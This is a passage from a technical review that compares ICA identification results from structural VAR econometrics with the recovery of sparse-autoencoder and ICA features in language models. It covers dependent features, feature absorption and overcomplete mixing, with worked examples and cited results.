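Montiel Olea and colleagues reply that the SVAR adds up the products τζ₁ and τζ₂, which are dependent. Traditional methods need only zero correlation, so they still estimate the effects of the products correctly, but ICA may return mixtures with no economic meaning. An economist who wants the effects of ζ₁ and ζ₂ themselves would need a nonlinear model that includes the volatility τ.

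The reply is convincing, although the Laplace example shows that ICA does not always fail. Interpretability researchers cannot use the original defence, because they define a feature as a property of the text that the model represents, and that definition does not require two properties to be independent.

### Activation length as a shared scale

The length of an activation can act as a shared scale too. If x = τAζ, dividing by the length removes τ exactly:

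$$\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}=\frac{A\zeta}{\lVert A\zeta\rVert}.$$

Liu and Han divide before subtracting the mean, so in their procedure the cancellation is exact only if τ also multiplies the mean.

For heavy-tailed features with mean zero, the kurtosis peaks are in the right place even without dividing each activation by its length, but the division stops tokens with a large τ from dominating the estimates. The division introduces some dependence, which is small if the new denominator, ‖Aζ‖, varies little. With 768 features of equal variance and perpendicular directions, ‖Aζ‖ varies by about 4 percent if the features are Laplace variables and by about 18 percent if they are on-off features active on 1 percent of tokens.

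Features with random signs and perpendicular directions stay mean independent after the division, because the length does not depend on the signs. On-off features lose mean independence, as in the earlier example with strengths 3 and 4.

The shared factor τ is also more of a problem for on-off features than for economic shocks, which have mean zero. A high value of one active feature makes a high τ more likely, which raises the expected value of the other. With the τ of the numerical example, two otherwise independent on-off features have a correlation of about 0.06 if each is active on half of tokens. The correlation falls below 0.001 if each is active on 1 percent of tokens, so the problem is small for a pair of sparse features.

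### Co-skewness and co-kurtosis

Shared volatility disturbs the fourth moments, but it leaves the zeros among the third moments intact. In the two-shock model,

$$E(s_1^2 s_2)=E(\tau^3)\,E(\zeta_1^2)\,E(\zeta_2)=0.$$

*Identifying Structural Vector Autoregressions via Non-Gaussianity of Potentially Dependent Structural Shocks* (Lanne, Liu and Luoto, 2024) builds on this. Its first condition is zero co-skewness, meaning E(s_i s_j s_k) is zero unless i, j and k are all the same. If the shocks are also uncorrelated and at most one has zero skewness, the data identify the whole impact matrix. If more than one has zero skewness, the data still identify the column of every skewed shock.

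Their second condition requires that E(s_i²s_j²) = 1 for every pair of unit-variance shocks and that all other mixed fourth moments are zero. If all but at most one of the shocks have excess kurtosis of the same sign, the impact matrix is again identified. The fourth-moment condition excludes shared volatility, so it is the more restrictive of the two. When both conditions hold, skewness can identify some shocks and heavy tails can identify the others.

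The first condition looks more promising for sparse features, which are strongly skewed. An analyst can check it by averaging s_i s_j s_k over tokens. Three on-off features violate it if all three are on together more often than they would be by chance, even when every pair is independent.

### Doing without whitening

All of these results assume uncorrelated sources, as whitening requires. Jiang (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions*, shows that neither whitening nor zero correlation is necessary. The directions can be recovered if one cumulant tensor of the sources, of third or higher order, is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal.

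The third-order version starts from centred data and a direction w. It computes a kind of covariance matrix in which each observation's weight is its position along w:

$$C(w)=E\left[(w^\top x)\,xx^\top\right]=A\,D(w)\,A^\top.$$

D(w) is diagonal, and its entry for source i is the third cumulant of s_i times a_iᵀw, where a_i is the source's column in A. Two directions w₁ and w₂ then give

$$C(w_1)\,C(w_2)^{-1}=A\,D(w_1)D(w_2)^{-1}A^{-1},$$

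so the columns of A are the eigenvectors of a matrix that the analyst can estimate. The same algebra identified A from covariance matrices in two periods with different shock variances. Here, two weightings of one sample replace the two periods. If w₁ is random, the eigenvalues are almost certainly distinct.

Jiang tested the method on simulated supply and demand data. The simulation included measurement error and omitted influences, both symmetric, which made the structural errors correlated. The table gives the mean squared error in estimating a demand slope of 1.5.

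| Noise level | FastICA, 500 observations | FastICA, 5,000 observations | Jiang's method, 500 observations | Jiang's method, 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.0009 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.021 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.052 | 0.0044 |

Without noise, FastICA was slightly better. At the highest noise level, more data made it worse, because it was converging to the wrong answer. Whitening had restricted it to uncorrelated sources, which the data did not contain.

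In a language model, the method could handle Gaussian noise across all the activation dimensions. Such noise distorts whitening, but its third cumulants are zero, so it drops out of C(w). Correlated features, however, can have nonzero third cross-cumulants. If two on-off features have covariance c and the first is active on a share p of tokens, then E(s₁²s₂), computed from the centred features, is (1 − 2p)c. When p is small, this is close to c, so correlated sparse features such as "December" and "Christmas" violate Jiang's condition as well as the usual one.

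The computation is light even for a wide layer, since C(w) is no larger than a covariance matrix. But hundreds of eigenvalues would lie close together, so small errors in C(w) could mix their directions. Jiang's simulations had two variables, so they do not show how serious this mixing would be in a wide layer.

The method also allows a new test, because it does not force its components to be uncorrelated. Economists assume that the shocks in an SVAR are uncorrelated, so significant correlations between the estimated shocks are evidence against the model.

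### One independent source among dependent ones

An economist who studies only monetary policy does not need the other shocks to be independent of each other. *Identification of one independent shock in structural VARs* (Fiorentini, Moneta and Papagni, 2024) proves that the data identify a shock's column if that shock is independent of all the others taken together. The others may depend on each other in any way, as long as they are uncorrelated. The shock of interest may even be Gaussian, provided no linear combination of the others is.

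In one of their simulations, with five variables and 1,000 observations, the four other shocks were dependent because they shared a joint t-distribution. The estimates of an effect whose true value was 4 averaged 3.97, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Ordinary ICA, which wrongly assumed that all five shocks were independent, also averaged 3.97 once its columns were in the right order, but with a standard deviation of 0.22. Dependence among the other shocks made its estimates somewhat less precise but did not bias the column of interest.

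Fiorentini and colleagues then estimated how a shock to US industrial production affects three measures of policy uncertainty, which probably depend on one another. Their method gave immediate effects of 0.487 on production and −0.087, −0.125 and −0.061 on the three measures. Ordinary ICA produced a column with almost the same effects, at 0.474, −0.083, −0.126 and −0.057.

An interpretability researcher interested in one feature could likewise test whether its component is independent of all the others jointly, using distance covariance on a subsample of tokens. If the test finds no dependence, dependence among the other components is no reason to distrust that feature's direction.

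## How features in text depend on one another

Many properties of text imply or exclude one another. A passage about football is also about sport, and a word used as a noun is not a verb at that position. On-off features like these are not even mean independent. They are usually correlated, so the assumption behind whitening also fails. ICA still returns directions, and in simple cases one can calculate which ones.

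### A general feature and its special case

Suppose "sport" is active on 10 percent of tokens and "football" on half of those. Let P equal one when sport is active and zero otherwise, and let C do the same for football. The activation is

$$x = Pa + Cb,$$

where a is the direction for sport and b is what the model adds for football. The covariance of P and C is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.045, so their correlation is

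$$\frac{0.045}{\sqrt{0.09\times 0.0475}}\approx 0.69.$$

The condition of zero co-skewness fails as well. With both features scaled to mean zero and unit variance, E(s_P² s_C) is about 1.8.

The same activation can also be written as

$$x = (P-C)\,a + C\,(a+b).$$

If P is a feature for sports and C is a feature for football, then P − C is a feature for sports other than football. It is never active together with C, but two rare features would seldom coincide even if they were independent, so their correlation is only slightly negative.

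| Pair of features | Correlation | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, football | 0.69 | 5.1 and 15.1 |
| Other sports, football | −0.05 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

ICA has to return an uncorrelated pair. If one component is sport, the other must be the difference between "other sports" and "football", and the two have excess kurtoses of 5.1 and 7.0. The pair with the largest total kurtosis has 15.0 for each component. In whitened coordinates, its components lie only 1.5 degrees from "other sports" and "football". The corresponding columns of the mixing matrix point along

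$$a-0.03\,b \quad\text{and}\quad a+1.03\,b.$$

ICA therefore returns directions close to a and a + b instead of a and b. Whitening is not the main cause, because Jiang's method, which uses third cumulants and skips whitening, would return similar directions, a − 0.06b and a + 1.06b.

The activations take only three values: 0, a and a + b. A model that adds b to a general sport direction produces these values, and so does a model with separate directions for football and for other sports. No statistic of the activations can therefore distinguish the two models, even with more data.

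An analyst can still recover the sport feature by rescaling the two components to run from zero to one and adding them. The greater risk is that an annotator mislabels the first component. Its strongest examples are about tennis, rowing and athletics, so the annotator may call it "sport" without noticing that football is missing.

An independence test can catch the problem. For the returned pair, E(s_i²s_j²) is about 0.03, whereas independence would give 1. But the correlation between the squares is only −0.06, so an analyst who checked only that correlation might conclude that the pair is nearly independent.

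### Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

SAEs produce nearly the same result for a different reason. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The SAE feature for a general property stays off in some special cases, and the features for those cases include the general property's direction instead.

Sparsity is the cause. With directions a and b, an SAE needs two active features for every football token, but with a and a + b it needs only one. Chanin and colleagues prove this with a family of SAEs whose directions are a and b + δa, where a and b are perpendicular and δ runs from 0 to 1. On football tokens the feature for sport has strength 1 − δ and the feature for football has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

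$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b+\delta a) = a+b,$$

which is exact for every δ. The average sparsity penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10},$$

where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both properties and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. Both shares are 0.05 in the sport example, so the penalty falls from 0.15 without absorption to 0.10 with full absorption. The proof lets the second direction grow longer as δ rises, which makes sparsity look cheaper than it is in an SAE with directions of fixed length. But even with unit-length directions, full absorption would lower the penalty to about 0.12.

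Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial activations with four known, perpendicular features, one active on 25 percent of samples and the others on 5 percent each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features could be active only together with the common one, the SAE learned the common feature's direction and the sum of the two features' directions. If the common feature also varied in strength, absorption was partial, and the SAE feature for the common one stayed weakly active in most samples where both were active.

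Chanin and colleagues found an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with "s", but on "short" a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for the first letter, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed a similar amount along the first-letter direction. Removing the first-letter part of the "short" direction eliminated most of that feature's effect on the model's spelling answer. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

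Absorption makes agreement between ICA and an SAE weaker evidence that a direction is real. If a general feature has direction a and its special case has direction b, both methods are likely to return a + b, even if the model computes the two features separately.

Absorption can also go the other way, with the general direction replacing the special ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of features that share a direction v. Each member has the direction v + αr_i, where the r_i are perpendicular to v and to each other, and several members can be active at once. When k members are active, representing each one separately costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active feature. Using v alone costs λ for the one active feature plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

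$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is 2α² for two active members and about 1.33α² for four. With a single active member, the shared direction alone is never the better solution. The members are independent in this model, so ICA would return the separate directions v + αr_i whatever the value of λ, provided there are no more members than dimensions. A strongly penalised SAE would give a different result.

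Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, and the SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Their evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is less direct. Adding a family's shared direction shifted the model's predictions towards the category's name, but adding a single member's direction had the same median effect. The experiment therefore supports a common subspace for the family but does not show that the model has a separate general feature.

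### Correlated words that help each other

Hierarchies are an extreme case of correlation. Prieto and colleagues studied ordinary correlations between words, in a setting where they knew every feature. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after leaving out common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and each of its 10,000 entries is one if the corresponding word appears there. They then trained a small network to compress these vectors f into far fewer dimensions and rebuild them. The rebuilt value of word i is

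$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where w_i is the word's direction, b_i is a constant (usually negative) and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference from other words.

With real text, Prieto and colleagues found that the network gave related words overlapping directions, so interference between them helped to reconstruct the words. If words appeared independently, interference would be noise, and the best solution would be to keep the directions nearly perpendicular and remove the remaining interference with ReLU. When "Christmas" was the only word in a sample, the network reconstructed it with a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. "December" and other related words raised the value, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the samples that contained "Christmas". The network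 relied even more on context for words connected with the Beatles, explaining over half of their variance in real samples but almost none when each appeared alone.

Overlap also allows smaller weights. Keeping d words apart requires directions whose squared lengths add up to about d, whereas projecting the words onto the m main dimensions of the data requires a total of only m. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is a tenth as large. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours overlap, and related words formed clearer clusters under it. The network used both strategies at once. With 800 dimensions, a purely linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

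These results come from a small network, and words appear together far more often within 20 paragraphs than features do at a single token. Prieto and colleagues also found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had already appeared in its input, which rewards the same kind of compression.

ICA treats overlap between features as noise and looks for readings in which the contributions of all other features cancel. The network of Prieto and colleagues instead keeps the contribution from "December" when it reads "Christmas". A researcher who removed that contribution would get a purer direction but a worse account of how the network rebuilds the word. Some words had sensible neighbours even though the network explained less than 30 percent of their variance, so a meaningful position in activation space does not show that the network represents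 a word accurately.

The other consequence is that overlap alone does not mislead ICA. Suppose there are as many features as dimensions, each with unit variance, and let Γ be their correlation matrix. The covariance matrix of x is then AΓAᵀ, and after whitening with V the feature directions satisfy

$$(VA)^\top(VA)=\Gamma^{-1}.$$

After whitening, the directions of two features with correlation ρ have a cosine of −ρ, whatever the angle between them was before. They are therefore perpendicular only if the features are uncorrelated, in which case ICA can find them. The directions for sport and football end up about 133 degrees apart, so no rotation of ICA's perpendicular axes can match both.

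### Mixing when too few features may be active

SAEs do not require uncorrelated features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that SAEs avoid this problem only with the right sparsity setting, L0, which is the average number of SAE features active at once.

Their smallest test has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40 percent of samples, so two are active on average. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution, set L0 to 1.8 and continued training. Its directions for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0 and none of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger or L0 got lower,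 and disappeared when the correlation was zero.

ICA has no setting that would fix this. The directions of the uncorrelated components closest to the five features, in mean squared error, are the columns of AΓ^(1/2). For a correlation of 0.4, the direction for each of features 1 to 4 would have a cosine of 0.22 with feature 0 and −0.03 with the other three. This is almost the same pattern as in the SAE with too low an L0. It is also the best case for ICA, because the search for non-Gaussianity may rotate the components further from the features.

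The SAE mixes features because mixing improves reconstruction. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 of them active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to choose the SAE with the wrong directions. Raising L0 to 11 later in training did not fully correct the directions, but lowering it from 20 to 11 did.

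Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct directions are not even a local optimum when L0 is too low. If feature j is active but left out while feature i is included, adding a small amount ε of direction j to direction i changes the expected error at a rate of

$$-2\,P(\text{such a sample})\;E[m_i m_j \mid \text{such a sample}],$$

where m_i and m_j are the features' strengths. This rate is always negative, so the proof predicts a positive component whenever two features are sometimes active together. It does not explain why the trained SAEs mixed nothing at zero correlation and picked up a negative component at −0.4. The proof leaves out the SAE's bias terms, which may account for the difference.

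For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for mixing indirectly by measuring the average absolute cosine between SAE directions, which rises when many directions contain a piece of the same feature. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best near the same value. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

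The agreement with probing is good evidence that very low values are harmful. The cosine alone is weaker evidence, because its justification assumes that the true directions are perpendicular. If a language model gives correlated features overlapping directions, as the network of Prieto and colleagues did, then the SAE with the smallest average cosine may not be the most accurate. The curve for one Gemma layer was also nearly flat over a wide range, so it could be used to rule out low values but not to pick the best one.

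### Dependence in the text, in the model and in the estimates

The claim that "features are dependent" can be about properties of the text, the variables a model represents, or the components a method returns, and evidence about one of these does not settle the others. In the sport example, the properties of the text have a correlation of 0.69. The model might represent sport and football, or football and other sports. ICA's components have a correlation of exactly zero but are still dependent.

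Dependence between properties of the text is the easiest kind to establish because it requires only counting, without a model. It varies with the collection of texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses SAE features to search datasets for properties that occur in the same documents, reports a link between "math" and "hope" in Tulu, a dataset for training chat models. That link is probably a quirk of Tulu and might be absent when ICA is run on activations from a different corpus.

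Learning what the model represents requires evidence about its internal structure or the effects of changing it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent a category with a general feature for whether the category applies and a small subspace in which each point stands for one of its members. This structure is closer to the pair a and b than to the pair a and a + b, so ICA would return the wrong pair.

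Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked SAE features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B when their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. This produced groups for countries, words and relations such as "capital city". Switching off the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. Such switches succeeded 96 percent of the time for facts about countries, 75 percent for translations and 48 percent for changes to verbs. But features in neighbouring layers can correlate simply because the model carries information forward, so these correlations are little evidence of dependence within one layer, which is what matters for ICA.

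Features that often occur together do not necessarily interact in the model's computation. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE that learns an interaction strength for each pair of features. These strengths had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pairs were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariances of ordinary SAE features.

Most published measurements concern the third kind of dependence, between estimated features. *MetaSAEs* reports that φ, the correlation between two features' on-off states, averages about 0.002 in absolute value across pairs in GPT-2 Large. A value this small can still reflect substantial dependence, because φ cannot fall far below zero for rare features. On average 64 of the 20,480 features were active at once, so the average feature was active about 0.3 percent of the time. Two features that are each active that often have a φ of about −0.003 if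 they are never active together, and −0.002 if they are active together about a third as often as independent features would be.

The SAE's training also affects the figure. A penalty that discouraged directions from being combinations of a few shared ones lowered the average by 7.5 percent at one setting, but stronger penalties raised it by 3 or 4 percent. The language model and the text were the same each time, so these differences come from the estimates.

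Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured dependence over longer stretches of text. They recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features for Gemma-2-2B were active in the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. Features that were often active together had similar directions, far more than chance would explain, and those for code and mathematics formed a distinct region. This fits the overlap that Prieto and colleagues found. However, the SAE had an average L0 of 41, well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the same layer, though their figure is for an SAE twice as wide. An SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features, which would make their directions more similar, so the similarity may come from the SAE rather than the model.

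*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures dependence between SAE features by mutual information, links the top 1 percent of pairs and obtains 814 clusters of at least four features. The clusters are useful for organising thousands of features, but their number does not show how far the features are from independent, because the method links 1 percent of pairs even when all the dependence is weak.

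To narrow down why two ICA components are dependent, a researcher can label a sample of tokens for the properties the components seem to represent. If the labels are independent but the components are not, the estimate or the labels are probably wrong. If the labels depend on each other as strongly as sport and football do, the components may be recombinations such as "football" and "other sports". In that case, even if the two components passed a test of independence, this would not show that the model uses those two features.

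## More features than dimensions

An economist can compute the shocks as A⁻¹u_t only because an SVAR usually has one shock per variable. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so A has no inverse, and ordinary ICA would have trouble recovering the features even if they were all independent.

### Directions and values

Suppose there are n features in d dimensions, with n larger than d. Some non-zero vector v then satisfies Av = 0, so the feature values s and s + v produce exactly the same activation. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, the best linear estimate of the values is

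$$\hat s = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}x = Ps, \qquad P = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A.$$

This estimate recovers a share P_jj of feature j's variance, where P_jj is the jth diagonal entry of P. Since P is a projection onto a d-dimensional space, its diagonal entries add up to d, and the average share across the n features is d/n. For 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that is 14 percent.

Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that the feature directions, which are the columns of the mixing matrix A, may be recoverable even when the sources are not. They restate Eriksson and Koivunen's 2004 theorem that, if the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the data identify A whenever no two of its columns are parallel. The theorem holds for any number of sources.

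The reason is an extension of the Darmois-Skitovich argument. The logarithm of the characteristic function of x is a sum with one term per source,

$$\log E\!\left[e^{iu^\top x}\right]=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\psi_j(u^\top a_j),$$

and each term varies only along its own direction a_j. Suppose a second model with other directions fits the same data. Subtracting its sum from this one gives zero. When functions along different directions add up to zero, each of them must be a polynomial near the origin. If a_j has no parallel column in the second model, ψ_j stands alone and must itself be a polynomial, which makes source j Gaussian. Every non-Gaussian direction therefore appears in both models.

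In the square case, the directions of Gaussian sources are undetermined only if there are at least two such sources. With more sources than dimensions, the direction of even one Gaussian source can be undetermined. For example, suppose the columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the third source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal show that the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) can produce the same data, because Gaussian noise can be moved into or out of the first two sources. They also prove that for almost all matrices A with d rows, the direction of a single Gaussian source is determined if there are at most d(d−1)/2 sources. For 768 dimensions that is 294,528, more than most SAEs have features. The non-Gaussian directions are identified however many Gaussian sources there are, so Gaussian noise spread over all the dimensions would not make them unidentifiable.

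All this assumes that the analyst knows the full distribution of x. In practice, algorithms use a few cumulants. Wang and Seigal first decompose the fourth-order cumulant tensor into one term per non-Gaussian source, then use the covariance matrix to find the Gaussian source. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) describes an algorithm that looks for the matrices a_ja_jᵀ instead of the vectors a_j. These matrices must be linearly independent, which allows up to d(d+1)/2 sources. The size of the fourth-order tensor is an obstacle for language models because it has about 14.6 billion distinct entries in 768 dimensions.

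### Three features in a plane

A small example shows how a particular cumulant can fail although the theorem holds. Three independent on-off features, each active on 1 percent of tokens, have directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The projection at angle φ from the first feature is

$$y(\varphi)=s_1\cos\varphi+s_2\cos(\varphi-120^\circ)+s_3\cos(\varphi-240^\circ).$$

Its cumulant of order r is the features' common cumulant κ_r times the sum of the r-th powers of the three cosines. Those sums are

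$$\sum\cos^2=\tfrac32,\qquad \sum\cos^3=\tfrac34\cos3\varphi,\qquad \sum\cos^4=\tfrac98,\qquad \sum\cos^6=\tfrac{30+3\cos6\varphi}{32}.$$

The variance is the same in every direction, so whitening only changes the scale. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, and is half that of a single feature.

| Angle from the first feature | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Sixth cumulant, at unit variance |
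|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 | 47.5 | 2,228 |
| 15° | 2.8 | 47.5 | 2,026 |
| 30° | 0 | 47.5 | 1,823 |
| 60° | −4.0 | 47.5 | 2,228 |

The sixth cumulant is 22 percent higher along a feature's axis than halfway between two axes, so an analyst can use it to find the three directions. A projection at 60 degrees points directly away from the third feature and therefore lies on that feature's axis. Skewness also works, because on-off features are lopsided. If each feature had a random sign, the skewness would be zero in every direction, and an analyst would need the sixth cumulant or a higher one.

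ICA can return only two components here, and it makes them perpendicular. Excess kurtosis is the same in every direction, so sampling noise determines which pair a kurtosis-based search returns. A new sample would give a different pair, as in a Gaussian subspace, but both components would have an excess kurtosis of 47.5 and look like excellent candidates for features.

Log-cosh does have a preference. For features this sparse, its average is lowest at right angles to one of the features, where that feature contributes nothing. The two components are then proportional to

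$$s_2-s_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_1-\tfrac12(s_2+s_3).$$

The starting point of the search determines which feature gets its own component. The other two share a component, one at each end, and its axis is 30 degrees from each feature's direction. An annotator who read both ends might label both features correctly, but the output would contain neither feature's direction.

An independence test would reject independence here, because E(y₁²y₂²) is about 16.8 for every perpendicular pair, compared with 1 for independent components. But the features themselves are independent. A failed test can therefore mean that there are more sources than dimensions, as well as that the sources are dependent or the rotation is badly estimated.

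### What sparsity adds

A scatter plot of the example would show the three feature directions clearly, because about 97 percent of tokens lie at the origin and nearly all the rest lie at the tips of the three feature vectors. This does not depend on the features being independent. The same directions would stand out if the first two features never occurred together, or occurred together five times as often as by chance.

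Sparsity also helps recover the features' values. Because the three directions add up to zero, the values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same activation, but the first has only one active feature. Choosing the sparsest set of values gives the right answer when one feature is active. It can fail when two are active if negative values are allowed, since (1, 1, 0) gives the same activation as the sparser (0, 0, −1). In the example, two or more features are active on only about 1 percent of the tokens where any is active.

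In general, if two explanations of the same activation have k active features each, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and produces a zero activation. If any 2k feature directions are linearly independent, that difference must be zero, so the explanation is unique. This requires 2k to be at most d, but n can be much larger than d.

When several features are active at every token, a feature's direction can be found by intersecting planes or larger subspaces. Activations at tokens where only features 1 and 2 are active span one plane, and those at tokens where only features 1 and 3 are active span another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The method therefore needs each feature to occur in different combinations with other features, but it doesn't need the features to be independent.

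### When two sparse autoencoders must agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this idea into a theorem about SAEs. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same feature values, up to order and sign. This definition avoids any reference to the model's true features. The theorem covers two SAEs that keep k features active per token and meet four main conditions:

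1. Both rebuild every activation with a small enough error.
2. For any two tokens, the directions active on either one are far enough from linear dependence. If D holds the directions and z is any set of values for those features, then (1−δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1+δ)‖z‖² for some δ below 1.
3. For each feature, some pair of tokens has that feature, and no other, in common. Any two features also appear in separate sets of active features that do not overlap.
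4. Within each set of active features, the strengths vary in all k dimensions.

The differences between the two SAEs then shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While writing the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original fourth condition was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The second condition is needed even if both runs learn the same dictionary. In the three-feature plane, any two of the three features can reconstruct any activation, so two SAEs with identical directions could disagree about which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this ambiguity exist for every k of at least 2.

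The theorem allows dependent features, including positively or negatively correlated ones, but its third condition rules out a feature that always comes with another. Football never appears without sport, for example, so any two tokens with football also have sport in common. Replacing "sport" and "football" with "other sports" and "football" gives a pair that meets the condition. Two runs could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and agree on the directions a for other sports and a + b for football, even if the model uses a for sport and b for football.

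Real SAEs are also a long way from the first condition. In the formal version of the theorem, with 40 active features and activations of length one, the permitted error is at most around 0.01. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had typical errors of about 0.4. Their agreement between runs is therefore an empirical matter:

| Type of SAE | Squared error | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
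|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, positive values only | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Positive and negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty for violating condition 2 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Allowing negative values increased it most. The penalty, although justified by the theory, reduced it slightly. The last version agreed almost perfectly between runs on artificial data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, but it was the least consistent of the four on Pythia. The artificial strengths were independent random numbers, with only the 40 largest kept at each point, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on correlated features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to find the best solution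 on real activations.

### A limit on how often features meet

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, ask instead whether the data admit more than one explanation. They write the activations as X = HV, where the rows of V are feature directions and H holds the feature values, none of them negative. Their conditions are that

- each token has at most a fixed, small number of features,
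- a feature's average strength when active is not close to zero,
- different directions are nearly perpendicular, and
- for any two features i and j, the share of i's tokens on which j is also active is far below 1/√n.

Any other explanation that meets these conditions has almost the same directions, except that it may split one feature into several. The result doesn't require a probability model for H or knowledge of n beforehand.

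The fourth condition allows considerable dependence between rare features. With 16,384 features, its limit of 1/√n is about 0.8 percent. If two features are each active on one token in 10,000, they could occur together ten times as often as by chance and still share only 0.1 percent of their tokens. But the limit is the same however common the features are, so it also excludes some independent features. Two independent features that are each active on 1 percent of tokens share about 1 percent of their tokens, which is over the limit.

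Chen and colleagues tested the limit on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions. The share of features that their SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or 6 percent. The most strongly linked pairs of features in a language model probably exceed the limit. At the highest correlation in GPT-2 Large, about 0.13, two equally rare SAE features share about 13 percent of their tokens. The limit of 1/√n for 20,480 features is 0.7 percent.

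| | ICA with too many sources | Nelson and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem identifies | Directions | Directions and values | Directions |
| Dependence allowed | None | Any, unless one feature always accompanies another | Co-occurrence far below 1/√n |
| Sport and football as a and b | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other sports and football as a and a + b | Excluded, since they never occur together | Allowed | Excluded, since the directions overlap too much |

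The last entry assumes that a and b are perpendicular and of similar length, which puts a and a + b about 45 degrees apart.

### More shocks than variables

Economists call an SVAR non-invertible when the current and past data do not determine the shocks. Having more shocks than variables always causes this, but timing can cause it too. Suppose a government announces tax changes a quarter before they take full effect, so that

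$$y_t=s_t+2s_{t-1}.$$

This series has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 2 between neighbouring quarters. So does y_t = 2e_t + e_{t−1}, where the e_t are also uncorrelated with unit variance. A regression on past values produces the second version, up to scale, and its residual is a mixture of old and new shocks:

$$e_t=0.5\,s_t+0.75\,s_{t-1}-0.375\,s_{t-2}+\dots$$

Last quarter's shock has more weight than this quarter's. An economist who interprets e_t as the tax shock would get both its timing and its effects wrong.

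If the shock is non-Gaussian, the two versions imply different distributions, and higher moments can distinguish them. The economist can then calculate the shock from later data, as s_t = y_{t+1}/2 − y_{t+2}/4 + y_{t+3}/8 and so on. This works because the example has one shock and one variable. If two shocks entered the series in the same way, the economist could not recover their separate values from any past or future data.

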